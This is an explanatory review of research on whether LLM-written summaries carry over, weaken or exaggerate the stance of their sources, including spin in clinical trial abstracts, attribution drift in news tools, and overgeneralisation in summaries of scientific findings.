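# Do AI summaries inherit the stance of their sources?

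## What it means for a summary to keep its source's stance

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns from huge amounts of text to produce more text, and summarising is one of its everyday uses. Browsers, search engines and office software now offer to condense a page at a click. Many of the pages people condense take an attitude to their subject: a columnist approves of a policy, or a trial report makes the most of a disappointing result. The summary may keep that attitude, weaken it, drop it or bring in a new one, and someone who reads only the summary cannot tell which has happened. Researchers have studied the problem under several names (spin, framing, slant, sentiment) and with methods that do not always measure the same thing. A small invented case helps to settle the vocabulary. Suppose a local newspaper prints this:

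> Leeford's new night bus is the best thing the council has done in years. It carries 1,900 people a week, double the forecast. Yes, it loses £3 on every passenger, but anyone who has stood in the rain at 2 a.m. hoping for a taxi knows that is money well spent. Every town should have one.

Here are three possible summaries.

- Adopting the praise: "Leeford's excellent night bus carries 1,900 people a week, double the forecast, and is well worth its £3-a-passenger loss. Other towns should follow."
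- Reporting the praise with attribution: "A columnist praises Leeford's night bus, which carries 1,900 people a week, double the forecast, and argues that it justifies a loss of £3 a passenger and that other towns should copy it."
- Dropping the praise: "Leeford's night bus carries 1,900 people a week, double the forecast, and loses £3 on every passenger."

The column's *stance* is the attitude it expresses towards its subject, in this case approval. Alarm and confidence are stances too. *Framing* is the choice of what to stress and how to word it, which influences a reader's judgement without changing the facts. The columnist mentions the loss in a sentence about rain and taxis, which makes it hardly seem to matter. *News is More than a Collection of Facts* (Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah, 2025) follows the communication scholar Robert Entman in treating framing as emphasising some aspects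 of an event and playing down others.

*Carry-over* means that the source's stance appears in the summary, as it does in both the adopting summary and the attributed one. *Attribution* is the wording that shows whose view it is, here "a columnist praises" and "argues". *Attenuation* means that the stance is weaker in the summary, as it would be if "the best thing in years" became "a welcome addition". The extreme case is dropping the praise altogether. *Added stance* is an attitude or degree of confidence that the source did not express. Calling the £3 loss "alarming" would add stance, and so would stating that the bus would succeed in any town, since the columnist only says that every town should have one.

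Added confidence is easy to overlook because changing one small word can introduce it. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) examines how language models treat hedges (words such as "may" or "suggests" that mark uncertainty) when they rewrite a text. Most of the models tested tended to make claims sound more certain, and instructions to preserve the original certainty reduced the problem without removing it. *Possible or Definite?* (2026) found the same tendency in clinical text. When models altered an uncertain diagnosis, they almost always made it definite. Subtler shifts and excessive hedging together made up less than 8% of the diagnoses compared.

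### The right outcome depends on the source

The adopting and attributed summaries of the night-bus column contain the same facts and the same praise, but only the attributed one names or describes the person giving the praise. This lets a reader ask whether a columnist is likely to know, when the opinion would otherwise look like a finding.

Deployed tools make this mistake. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) gave three commercial tools up to 300 documents about the legal fight over TikTok and asked questions a reporter would ask. Of 40 responses, 12 contained at least one unsupported statement. Few of these were invented names or numbers. In one recurring error, which the researchers call attribution drift, tools stated a source's opinion without attributing it. A senator's opinion from a hearing became an uncontested statement about TikTok's dangers, and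 worries that a news article had quoted from a source became the tool's own assertions. Sometimes a tool wrote "is seen as" without saying who held the view. The sample is small and one person did all the annotation, so the rate means little, but the kind of error is clear enough. Nearly all the cases were classed as "miscellaneous" because the study used a standard error taxonomy built around fabrication.

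A good summary of an opinion piece attributes the author's view to the author and keeps it about as strong as it was in the original. A summary can attribute a view correctly and still weaken it. Liscio and colleagues give the example of a news story that quotes campaign groups condemning an American climate plan. "The NGOs criticized the US plan" is accurate and attributes the view correctly, but it leaves out most of the condemnation. *Fane at SemEval-2025 Task 10* (2025), an entry in a language-analysis competition, gives an idea of how much information can be lost this way. The task was to identify whether a news article casts a person or organisation as protagonist, antagonist or innocent. GPT-4o got this right in 93% of cases from the full article, 95% from a summary written to preserve the framing, and 69% from a neutral summary.

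A summary of a trial report, however, should follow the trial's results when the report's wording is more favourable than they are. Medical researchers use the word *spin* for reporting that makes a study's result look better than its data support. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the abstract of a breast cancer trial with 400 patients, which concludes that treatment A was "at least as effective as comparator B". The main measure was time until the cancer progressed. The hazard ratio, which compares the rate of progression under the two treatments, was 0.92, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.74 to 1.14. A ratio below 1 favours treatment A, but the interval includes values on both sides of 1, so the trial did not show that A was better and did not rule out that it was somewhat worse. A summary that repeats the abstract's optimism misleads the patient.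 Writing "The authors conclude that A is at least as effective" only partly fixes this, because a lay reader has no way to discount the authors' conclusion.

*AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) gives arguments for and against softening the tone of news reports. Partisan news increases hostility between parties, and relentless negativity drives people away from news altogether, so a calmer version may help. But a journalist's tone and emphasis show readers how urgent or important an event is, and can also reveal the journalist's own leaning. If a summary removes the loaded wording but keeps the one-sided choice of facts, its bias may be harder to notice than the original's.

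### Paired and before-and-after designs

In a *paired design*, researchers take two versions of a text that differ in stance but match in content as far as possible, have a model summarise both, and compare the summaries. Yun and colleagues used 30 abstracts of cancer trials that oversold a statistically non-significant result. An earlier research team had edited each abstract to remove the spin, keeping the new version within 25 words of the original's length. That team had also replaced drug names with labels like "treatment A", so that nobody could use what they already knew about the drug.

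Since the two versions of a text differ in almost nothing but spin, spin is the likely cause of any gap between their summaries. But some of the gap may come from different facts as well as different wording. In the breast cancer pair, the edited version adds time to treatment failure and the number of deaths, and drops a couple of flattering secondary figures. The editors could hardly have avoided such changes, because leaving things out is part of how spin works. A paired design also can't show how often slanted texts turn up in real life, because the researchers chose the texts.

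A *before-and-after design* starts from texts as they are. The researcher scores each source and its summary on the same scale and counts the changes. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had a model label product reviews and broadcast interviews as positive, neutral or negative, and label the summaries likewise. Their measure is the fraction of items whose label changes:

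φ = (number of items where source label ≠ summary label) ÷ (number of items)

One case is a rambling review of a Samsung tablet. The reviewer calls the tablet fun and useful, complains about the storage, says they enjoy it most of the time, and finally decides to return it. The review was labeled "neutral", but its summary, which is mostly about the faults, was labeled "negative". It is debatable whether the summary changed the stance, since a person who is returning a tablet has arguably been negative about it all along.

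Xia and colleagues applied the same design to 13,777 American news articles, each summarized by three different browsers, and scored articles and summaries with the same tools. The design's main advantage is realism, since users of those browsers would see these summaries. It is less suited to explaining why a summary scores differently from its article. A summary may come out calmer just because it is short, which leaves less room for anger, and written in a flat style. Xia and colleagues say that their audit cannot identify the mechanism. A paired design partly avoids this problem by comparing one summary with another, so that brevity and house style affect both.

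### A carry-over ratio

Studies report their results on different scales, which makes it hard to say whether one found more carry-over than another. The following ratio is this reference's own yardstick, and does not come from the literature. It applies to paired designs:

carry-over ratio = (score of the favourable version's summary − score of the plain version's summary) ÷ (score of the favourable source − score of the plain source)

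Suppose a rater scores how favourable each text is from 0 to 10, and gives the favourable source 8 and the plain one 4. If their summaries score 7 and 4, the summaries differ by 3 points and the sources by 4. The ratio is therefore 0.75, meaning the summaries kept three quarters of the difference in stance. A ratio of 1 would mean they kept all of it, and 0 that they kept none. A ratio above 1 would mean the summariser exaggerated the difference, and a ratio below 0 that it reversed the difference.

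Now suppose the summaries score 8 and 7. The favourable version keeps its score, but the summariser has made the plain version more favourable, raising it from 4 to 7. The ratio falls to 1 ÷ 4, or 0.25, which on its own would suggest strong attenuation. The added stance shows up in the average, which rises from 6 for the sources to 7.5 for the summaries, so anyone using the ratio needs to look at the averages as well.

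The ideal ratio depends on the sources. Two versions of a trial report rest on the same data, so their summaries should score about the same, at whatever level the data support, and the ratio should be close to 0. For two columns that disagree about a night bus, it should be close to 1, provided the summaries attribute the opinions. The ratio doesn't measure attribution, however, because a rater asked how much approval a text conveys could easily give the same score to a summary that adopts the Leeford column's opinion and one that attributes it to the column.

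The fraction has the practical advantage of largely cancelling out a rater's habit of spreading scores widely, as long as the same rater scores both sources and summaries. The habit increases the numerator and denominator alike. Other methods compare whole distributions of sentiment scores, or count how much of a source's moral language survives, so they measure slightly different things.

### Why factual checks miss a change of stance

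Automatic checks for factual consistency may not catch changes of stance. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) describes a common type of check, in which tools such as FactCC and SummaC judge whether the source supports the summary's sentences. These tools rely on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one passage follows from another. Xia and colleagues ran a similar check with GPT-5.5, which split each summary into self-contained sentences and marked each one as supported, contradicted or unverifiable.

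Checks like these test whether the source supports what the summary says, but not whether the summary leaves out something in the source. For example, a summary of the Leeford column might read, "Leeford's night bus loses £3 on every passenger." The source supports every word, so the summary scores 100%, but a reader would mistake the column for an attack on the bus.

A summary can change its source's stance by leaving facts out, even if everything it includes is accurate. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) classes this as cherry-picking and gives a German example. A conservative newspaper reported a survey in which half of the respondents thought the political programmes of the public broadcaster ARD were balanced and 22% thought they leaned left. It omitted the 19% who thought ARD was conservative, a figure that would have weakened the suggestion of left-wing bias. *Extractive is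 not Faithful* (2022) showed that even a summary made up entirely of sentences copied from the source can alter the source's meaning.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, says these methods are limited because a claim can be logically sound and still mislead readers, who infer more from it than the premises support. Readers assume, for instance, that a summary mentions what mattered most in the source, but checking its logic can't establish that it does.

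Factual consistency checks can also miss changes in tone. "The senator criticised the bill" passes whether the senator in the source was mildly doubtful or furious. In the browser audit by Xia and colleagues, the source supported 82.8% of the sentences in an average summary and contradicted only 2.5%, yet 56.1% of the articles that expressed anger received summaries that expressed less of it. Liscio and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate how well summaries of 60 news articles preserved the passages with moral framing. They found no significant correlation between those ratings and scores from SummaC or another consistency metric, QAFactEval.

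### Language models as judges

Measuring stance therefore requires reading the summaries for it. With tens of thousands of summaries, the reader is usually an *LLM judge*, a language model that scores texts in place of human raters. Its main weakness is that a text's tone may influence its scores, which is a particular problem when measuring stance.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, measured how LLM judges react to appealing but irrelevant features of an answer. They took pairs of answers for which people had already picked the better one, then had a model rewrite both so that the worse answer gained such a feature and the better one lost it. In their example of sentiment bias, the correct answer presents the fact that 0.9 is greater than 0.11 as regrettable news, while the wrong answer presents the claim that 0.11 is greater than 0.9 as wonderful and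 exciting. In their example of assertiveness bias, the wrong answer begins with "Undoubtedly". They then counted how many of a judge's correct verdicts became wrong after the rewriting.

| Judge | Verdicts flipped by cheerful tone | Verdicts flipped by assertive tone |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | 5.5% | 5.9% |
| o4-mini | 8.3% | 10.3% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 22.3% | 35.3% |
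| Prometheus-7B-V2.0 | 51.4% | 68.4% |

Prometheus, a small model trained specifically to judge, did worst, and the stronger general-purpose models were much steadier. All five models are older than the best models of late 2026, and picking the better of two answers is a different task from rating how favourable a summary is. Still, a susceptibility of even 5 or 10% matters when the effect under study is a change of tone.

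*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that most LLM judges at the time marked down answers that expressed doubt, even though the doubt did not affect whether the answers were correct. Using such a judge to compare two summaries therefore risks rewarding the one that changed "may" to "is".

The judge may also confuse stance with emotional tone. The two often differ: "It is a disgrace that Leeford waited so long for a night bus" is an angry sentence in favour of the bus. *Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection* (2024) found that models tended to label positive-sounding texts as support and negative-sounding ones as opposition. The wording of the prompt matters too. *What is Sentiment Meant to Mean to Language Models?* (2024) compared prompts on texts that already had stance labels. Asking for stance recovered the labels best, asking for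 emotional valence did worst, and asking for "sentiment" fell somewhere in between, so a study that measures sentiment only approximates stance.

A judge model's errors can look like changes between a source and its summary. Alessa and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-4o-mini, on 500 product reviews, and it matched the reviewers' own star ratings 92% of the time. If its errors on a review and on that review's summary were independent, it would report a changed label in about 15% of pairs where nothing had changed (1 − 0.92²). For three of the four summarising models, the measured rate of change on product reviews was between 14.5% and 16%. The errors are surely not independent, because when the judge mislabels a review it will often mislabel the summary in the same way, and star ratings are only a rough guide to the correct label. The true rate of false changes is therefore lower, though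 it is hard to say by how much.

The measured size of an effect can also depend on the judge. Yun and colleagues had three models read plain-language summaries of the trial abstracts and rate, from 0 to 10, how beneficial the treatment seemed. Summaries of the spun abstracts scored higher by 2.47 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge, 3.59 with GPT-4o Mini and 4.32 with OpenBioLLM 70B. The choice of model to write the summaries made much less difference. The judges read only the summaries, so the summaries must have differed, and the gap looks real. Its size looks uncertain, particularly because no human raters scored the same summaries.

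Human raters are the obvious remedy, and most of the better studies use some. Xia and colleagues compared their automated labels with human ones on 25 articles and 75 summaries. For the measures of political slant and negative emotion, agreement ranged from 74% for fear to 92% for stance towards Democrats. But people also disagree about stance. In *Beyond Polarization* (2026), four graduate students sorted 40 statements into oppose, neutral and support, and all four agreed on only 37.5%. The researchers then compared each student's labels, and the model's, with the consensus of the other three students. The model did at least as well as the student in 94% of the comparisons, but that figure includes ties, which are common on a three-point scale.

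## Clinical trials whose abstracts oversell the result

Researchers running a clinical trial normally name one measurement in advance, the primary outcome, by which they will judge the treatment. If treated patients do no better on it than chance could explain, the trial has failed to show a benefit. The abstract can still give the opposite impression, as in the breast cancer example from Yun and colleagues, where a non-significant result became "at least as effective". To support that claim, researchers have to set in advance how much worse a treatment may do and still count as good enough, then show that it is very unlikely to be worse than that, not just fail to find a difference.

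Chiu, Grundy and Bero (2017), in *'Spin' in published biomedical literature*, reviewed 35 reports on spin. In several of the reports on non-significant trials, the most common kind of spin was to present a trial's failure to show that one treatment was better, which it had been designed to do, as evidence that the two were equally good. Authors can also emphasize whichever results were favorable. Another abstract used by Yun and colleagues concerns an addition to colposcopy, an examination of the cervix, that was meant to find more precancerous changes. Among women with mildly abnormal test results, the combination found such changes in 14.4%, compared with 11.4% for colposcopy alone, and the authors called this "a clinically meaningful increase". Across all the women in the trial, the figures were 21.8% and 19.9%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

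The most widely used definition of spin covers such reporting whatever the motive, so calling an abstract spun doesn't accuse anyone of dishonesty. The definition does make spin a matter of judgement, and estimates of how common it is vary. In five audits that Chiu and colleagues collected, 40% to 68% of abstracts for trials with a non-significant primary outcome had spin, with a median of 60.5%. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) gives a range of 47% to 71%, depending on the field. *Spin in the Titles and Abstracts of Allergy and Immunology* reports spin in 35 of 66 trials. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* reports it in 25 of 71, mostly in phrases such as "encouraging" or "trend toward improvement".

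Most of these audits looked only at disappointing trials. For trials designed to show that a treatment is better, whatever their result, Chiu and colleagues give a median of 16.3%, based on just two audits. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, found that outside the social sciences and humanities, claims tend to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion. A tool that reads only abstracts is therefore probably more exposed to overselling than one that reads whole papers.

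### An experiment on clinicians

Yun and colleagues took their 30 pairs of abstracts from an experiment on people, which Boutron, Altman and colleagues describe in *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (2014). The experiment, known as SPIIN, was registered under the title *impact of spin on the interpretation of results of randomized trials*, and the registration record explains how the spin was removed. One researcher rewrote each abstract according to fixed guidelines, a second checked it, and they settled disagreements by discussion. They also deleted the names of the authors, the journal and the trial so that a famous name could not sway readers.

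Three hundred clinicians each read one abstract, and half of them read a version with spin. Unlike typical doctors, they had published trials, run them or reviewed grant applications for them. They rated how likely treatment A was to benefit patients, from 0 (very unlikely) to 10 (very likely). According to The ASCO Post's *Abstract 'Spin' Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome*, the average rating was 3.6 with spin and 2.9 without, a difference of 0.71 points (confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35). Readers of the spun abstracts also rated the trials as less rigorous, which suggests that some of them noticed something wrong, even though as a group they rated the treatment higher.

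### Twenty-two models and the same abstracts

Yun and colleagues gave the pairs to 22 language models: seven commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, eight general models with downloadable weights, and seven adapted to medicine. They tested each model on identifying whether an abstract contained spin, answering the questions that the clinicians had answered, and writing a plain-language summary.

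Average accuracy on the first task was 0.67, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Six models scored above 0.80, and a few scored exactly 0.5 because they gave every abstract the same label. Models with medical training were not consistently more accurate.

The prompt may explain part of this weak result. It gave a one-sentence definition of spin with two examples, and asked for a yes or no. *Characterizing Spin in Psychiatric Clinical Research Literature Using Large Language Models* (Perlis, 2025) gave GPT-4 Turbo a definition and a set of categories of spin, and tested it four times on each of 60 abstracts from the SPIIN experiment. The model was right 95.8% of the time. It caught every spun abstract, and wrongly reported spin in about 9% of its readings of clean ones. GPT-4 Turbo was not among the 22 models, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the better prompt from that of the different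 model. But it shows that a model of that generation could recognise this kind of spin when the prompt described it fully.

On average, the models rated the treatment 3.38 points higher when given the spun abstract, nearly five times the clinicians' gap. Two small medical models had the smallest and largest gaps, BioMedGPT 7B at 1.24 and AlpaCare 7B at 6.05. GPT-4o's gap was 3.13 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 2.50. For 21 of the 22 models, the gap was larger than 1.35, the top of the clinicians' confidence interval. Even the six models that were best at detecting spin generally had larger gaps than the clinicians. GPT-4o Mini, for example, rated the colposcopy treatment 7 out of 10 from the spun abstract and 3 from the edited one.

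Yun and colleagues conclude that language models are more susceptible to spin than humans, but "than experts in clinical trials" would be more accurate. Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019) ran similar experiments with patients and their carers, using news stories about drug studies (*Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of "spin" in health news stories*). They found that spin raised the perceived benefit by 1.7 points for stories about preclinical research, 1.8 for early trials without randomisation and 2.3 for large randomised trials. These numbers are only roughly comparable with Yun and colleagues' results, because the texts were news stories rather than abstracts and the studies behind them were different. But 2.3 is much closer to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 2.50 than to the clinicians' 0.71, so the models read trial abstracts more like members of the public than like trial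 experts.

Some of the difference may also come from how raters use the scale. The clinicians' average ratings were low for both versions, perhaps because people who have run trials hesitate to credit a treatment based on one abstract. A model that uses the whole range from 0 to 10 will produce bigger gaps from the same change of opinion.

### How much spin reached the summaries

To get the summaries, Yun and colleagues told each model that a fifth grader had asked what the passage meant, and asked for a version a child that age could understand. Three of the models then served as judges and rated the treatment again from the summaries alone. The judges' gaps vary widely, but the ratio of each gap to the same judge's gap for the original abstracts varies much less, so the judges mostly agree on how much spin survived. The last column shows this ratio, which is the carry-over ratio defined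 earlier.

| Judge | Gap when reading the abstracts | Gap when reading the summaries | Carry-over ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.50 | 2.47 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 3.57 | 3.59 | 1.01 |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | 4.40 | 4.32 | 0.98 |

The three judges differ a lot in how strongly spin affects them, but the summaries affected each judge almost exactly as much as the abstracts did. The ratio of the summaries' effect to the abstracts' effect is therefore close to 1, when for two reports of the same trial it ought to be close to 0. Yun and colleagues leave open whether summarising amplifies spin, but by this measure it neither amplified nor weakened it on average. Each figure averages over summaries by all 22 models, so some models may have added spin while others removed it.

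The published examples suggest what the judges were responding to. One trial tested a treatment for people with up to three brain tumours. OpenBioLLM's summary of the spun abstract correctly reports that the treatment made no difference to how long patients lived or stayed independent, but it ends with the benefit that tumours came back less often. Its summary of the edited abstract also mentions the slower progression, but ends by saying that the treatment was no better than observation "for most outcomes". Both summaries report the failure, but they differ in what comes last and how much space they give the good news. Checking the individual facts would turn up little wrong with either.

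Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B did worse with a leukaemia trial. When summarizing the spun abstract, it wrote that the medicine "didn't really change how long the kids lived", and a few sentences later that using it "was a good thing for survival". It also reported that girls did better on the treatment than boys, the kind of subgroup result that authors emphasize when the main result is disappointing. When summarizing the edited abstract, it wrote simply that the treatment wasn't better than the regular medicine.

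No people rated these summaries. All three judges are among the 22 models under test, and the table shows that spin swayed them far more than it swayed the clinicians. A parent reading the brain tumour summary might give the sentence about survival more or less weight than a model does. The prompt is also unusual, because explaining a trial to a ten-year-old leaves little room for confidence intervals. A doctor who asked for a two-paragraph digest might get something more guarded.

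### Asking for spin first

Yun and colleagues tried three ways of making the ratings more resistant to spin. The simplest was to tell the model, correctly, whether the abstract contained spin and that spun abstracts deserve more scepticism. The second used the same prompt but replaced the correct answer with the model's own earlier verdict. In the third, called detect-then-interpret prompting, the model decided whether the abstract contained spin and then rated the treatment in the same reply.

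They repeated the tests on another 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research, in which earlier auditors had found spin. Nobody had rewritten these by hand, so GPT-4o produced the clean versions, following the instructions that Boutron and Altman's team had written for people. The figures below are average gaps in the benefit rating across all models.

| Prompt | 30 cancer pairs | 150 further pairs |
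|---|---|---|
| Rating question only | 3.38 | 1.99 |
| With the correct spin label | 1.94 | 1.05 |
| With the model's own spin label | 2.59 | 2.00 |
| Detect, then interpret | 1.14 | Some reduction, but less than on the cancer pairs |

On the cancer abstracts, detect-then-interpret prompting reduced the gap for all 22 models. GPT-4o's gap fell from 3.13 to 0.90, close to the clinicians' 0.71, and Gemini 1.5 Flash's fell from 2.50 to 0.10. The gap for Med42 70B, a medical model, fell only from 4.83 to 3.60.

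Surprisingly, this prompt worked better than giving models the correct label. If models went wrong because they failed to notice spin, the correct label should have been hard to improve on. The prompt also helped models that were bad at detecting spin. Yun and colleagues relate the result to research in which models do better when they reason step by step, but this prompt asked only for a yes or no and a number, which left no room for written reasoning.

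A more likely explanation, at least for part of the effect, is that the prompt made the models give lower ratings in general. It told them to be more sceptical of spun abstracts, and a model can follow that instruction by taking off a few points without weighing the evidence any better. AlpaCare's gap went from 6.05 to −1.29, which means it ended up rating treatments lower when the abstract was spun. In the colposcopy example, GPT-4o Mini lowered its rating of the spun abstract from 7 to 4, but it also lowered its rating of the honest one from 3 to 2. That is a single pair, and a general loss of a point would be a minor drawback if the prompt removed most of the gap. It would still matter if the prompt made models underrate treatments that work, and the main test couldn't show whether it does, because none of the abstracts came from a trial that had met its primary outcome.

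All the results were weaker for the further 150 abstracts. Average accuracy at detecting spin was 0.60, so the models would sometimes have labelled a spun abstract as trustworthy, which may be why their own labels did not help. The starting gap was smaller, at 1.99 instead of 3.38, for at least two possible reasons. GPT-4o may have left some of the spin in when it rewrote the abstracts, as Yun and colleagues suspect, or the originals may have been less heavily spun than a set that researchers had picked for an experiment on spin. The gaps between summaries shrank too, to 0.80 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge, 1.69 with GPT-4o Mini and 1.70 with OpenBioLLM. Gaps remained with all three judges, so the effect isn't confined to 30 cancer abstracts, but 3.38 is probably a high estimate for ordinary medical reading.

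Yun and colleagues tested all of these remedies on ratings. They did not ask any model to look for spin and then write a summary, so their study doesn't show whether that instruction would improve summaries. It might not, because a model can correct a rating by lowering a number, but to correct a summary it has to choose different facts, put them in a different order and draw a different conclusion. The model also can't supply the main result if the abstract leaves it out.

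### Wording or missing facts

Missing results also make it harder to say what the experiment measured, because the two versions of an abstract differ in facts as well as wording. In the colposcopy passages that Yun and colleagues print, the spun version gives figures for the women with mildly abnormal tests and reports a meaningful increase. The edited version gives figures for the whole trial and states that the combination "was not more effective than colposcopy alone". A program that was insensitive to tone and simply treated the last sentence of each abstract as true would also produce a large gap.

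That edited conclusion is arguably too firm in the other direction. The trial did not find a significant difference, which is weaker than finding no difference, and the error in the breast cancer abstract came from missing the same distinction. A safer version would have been "The trial did not show that the combination was more effective." So part of the gap, perhaps a small part, may come from clean versions that pulled the ratings below what the data support.

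A patient who reads a summary of a spun abstract comes away with too high an opinion of the treatment, whether the cause is favourable wording or a missing number. The cause matters more to anyone trying to build a better summariser, because better training or prompting might fix a wording problem, but a model that lacks the facts needs the full paper or the trial's registration record.

In *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues (2026) give evidence that missing facts explain much of the misreading. They asked OpenAI's o1 whether each of 250 cancer trials from leading journals had succeeded, showing it either the abstract's conclusions alone or the title and whole abstract. Of these trials, 104 had missed their primary outcome. o1 judged ten of the failed trials successful from the conclusions alone but not from the title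 and whole abstract. In six of the ten, the conclusions never mentioned the primary outcome. Another reported an improvement in a subgroup, and another mixed a failed primary outcome with better secondary ones without saying which was which. The remaining two weren't spin. Their conclusions named the better treatment, and o1 took it for the new one when it was the control.

For comparison, they read ten randomly chosen failed trials that o1 had judged correctly, and only one left the overall primary result out of its conclusions. One researcher did the sorting, and the numbers are very small. But in these ten cases, the rosy conclusion no longer misled o1 when it read the whole abstract, which included both the conclusion and the results.

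A cleaner version of the experiment by Yun and colleagues would keep every figure the same in both abstracts and change only the interpretation. Any remaining gap would then be due to the wording.

### Newer models

Every model in the study dates from 2023 or 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated the summary experiment with models from 2025 or 2026. Research on spin has generally been slow to adopt new models. Ajdovec and colleagues published in 2026 but used 7- and 8-billion-parameter models of the same generation, such as Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, so that everything would run on one graphics card. The models had to judge whether a trial's reported outcome matched the one it had announced, which helps to catch authors who swap a failed outcome for a better one. Three of the models voting together were right 90% of the time. The explanations that the models gave for their answers were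 useful in more than half of cases and included something invented in about a tenth.

The closest test of recent models is by Windisch (2026), in *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification*. Windisch asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 whether each of the 250 cancer trials used by Koechli and colleagues had met its primary outcome. Given the title and abstract, each model was right 96% or 97% of the time and mistook only 2% to 4% of the failed trials for successes, or two to four trials out of 104. If spin was as common in the abstracts of these failed trials as in the least spun group that Chiu and colleagues list for such trials, about 40 of the 104 contained some, and the models must have classified nearly all of those correctly despite it.

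Some of the models' answers may have come from their training data rather than the abstracts. Given only a paper's identification number, the models predicted the result correctly 63% to 67% of the time, compared with 58% for always answering "success". To check whether the models were using the text, Windisch also reversed the reported outcome in each abstract, and their answers matched the altered version in at least 96% of cases. But the edits changed both the results and the conclusions in every abstract, so this check didn't test how the models handle spin, where disappointing results are paired with a positive conclusion.

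The question also helped the models by directing them to the primary outcome. GPT-4o did nearly as well on this question in the study by Koechli and colleagues, with 93% accuracy from the title and abstract. But in the study by Yun and colleagues, its ratings rose by 3.13 points when the abstract was spun. The two studies used different trials, but it seems that a model can correctly identify that a trial failed and still rate the treatment favorably. The high scores of the 2025 models therefore don't settle how they would rate or describe the treatment.

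Recent work on trial summaries has focused on whether their statements are supported. *Faithful by Design* (2026) used three models to summarise 200 trials for three different audiences, and checked the summaries against the trial records using natural language inference. In one condition, the researchers placed ten published abstracts in the prompt before each record, hoping the extra background would keep the summaries accurate. If those abstracts resemble those that auditors have examined, some of them oversell their results, which could make a model's summary of a different trial too optimistic about the treatment.

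## Scientific summaries that claim more than the study

A faithful summary of a spun abstract repeats the spin. A summary can also mislead when its source is careful, if the model states the finding more broadly or more confidently than the researchers did. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) checked 4,900 summaries by ten language models for this kind of overstatement. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 2 to ones current in March 2025, such as ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek. Most summaries covered one of 200 abstracts, half from medical journals such as *The Lancet* and half from general science journals such as *Nature*. The other 600 covered full medical articles.

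Researchers checked every source and every summary for three kinds of broad conclusion.

- A *generic* makes a claim about a whole category of people or things, without a word like "some" or "75%" to limit it. One abstract reported that disinformation had harmed "participants' climate change beliefs". ChatGPT-4 wrote that it undermines "individuals' beliefs in climate change".
- A *present-tense* conclusion turns what happened in a study into what happens in general. In one abstract, drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" early heartbeats than avoiding caffeine. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them.
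- An *action-guiding* conclusion recommends something. One abstract described its results as "supporting the use of the Mediterranean diet" in heart patients, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that the diet "should be considered" as a preferred approach.

In 200 summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, 51 introduced a generic, 41 changed the past tense to the present and 5 added a recommendation. Two researchers coded the texts. A third, who did not know where each text came from, recoded 100 of them and largely agreed.

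Several of these changes often appear in the same summary. One trial's abstract concluded that the diabetes drug dulaglutide, at weekly doses of 0.75 or 1.5 mg, was better than a placebo at controlling blood sugar through 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, with no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 70B wrote that dulaglutide "is an effective and safe treatment option" for controlling blood sugar in youths with type 2 diabetes. Changing "was" to "is" extends the result from the patients in the trial to every young person with the disease. The model also left out the 26-week period and the placebo, so a reader could think that the benefit has no time limit and that the drug had beaten other treatments. It dropped the disappointing result on body mass and added "safe", which wasn't in the abstract's conclusion.

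### How often the models broadened a finding

Peters and Chin-Yee measured the overall effect by counting the summaries with a broad conclusion and subtracting the number of sources that already had one. Twenty of the 100 medical abstracts had one. The table shows the difference across 100 summaries for each of three prompts: a plain request for a summary, a request to work step by step, and a request to avoid inaccuracies.

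| Model | Plain request | Step by step | Avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 17 | 26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 30 | 36 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 21 | not tested | not tested |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 31 | not tested | not tested |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69 | 56 | 73 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 48 | 67 |
| Claude 2 | −1 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 19 | 4 |
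| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20 | not tested | not tested |

The paper's headline result, that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 overgeneralised in 26 to 73% of cases, comes from the figures for these models. This understates the problem in one way, because 20 of the abstracts were already broad and the models could broaden only the other 80. LLaMA 3.3 broadened 73 of those 80 when the prompt asked it to avoid inaccuracies.

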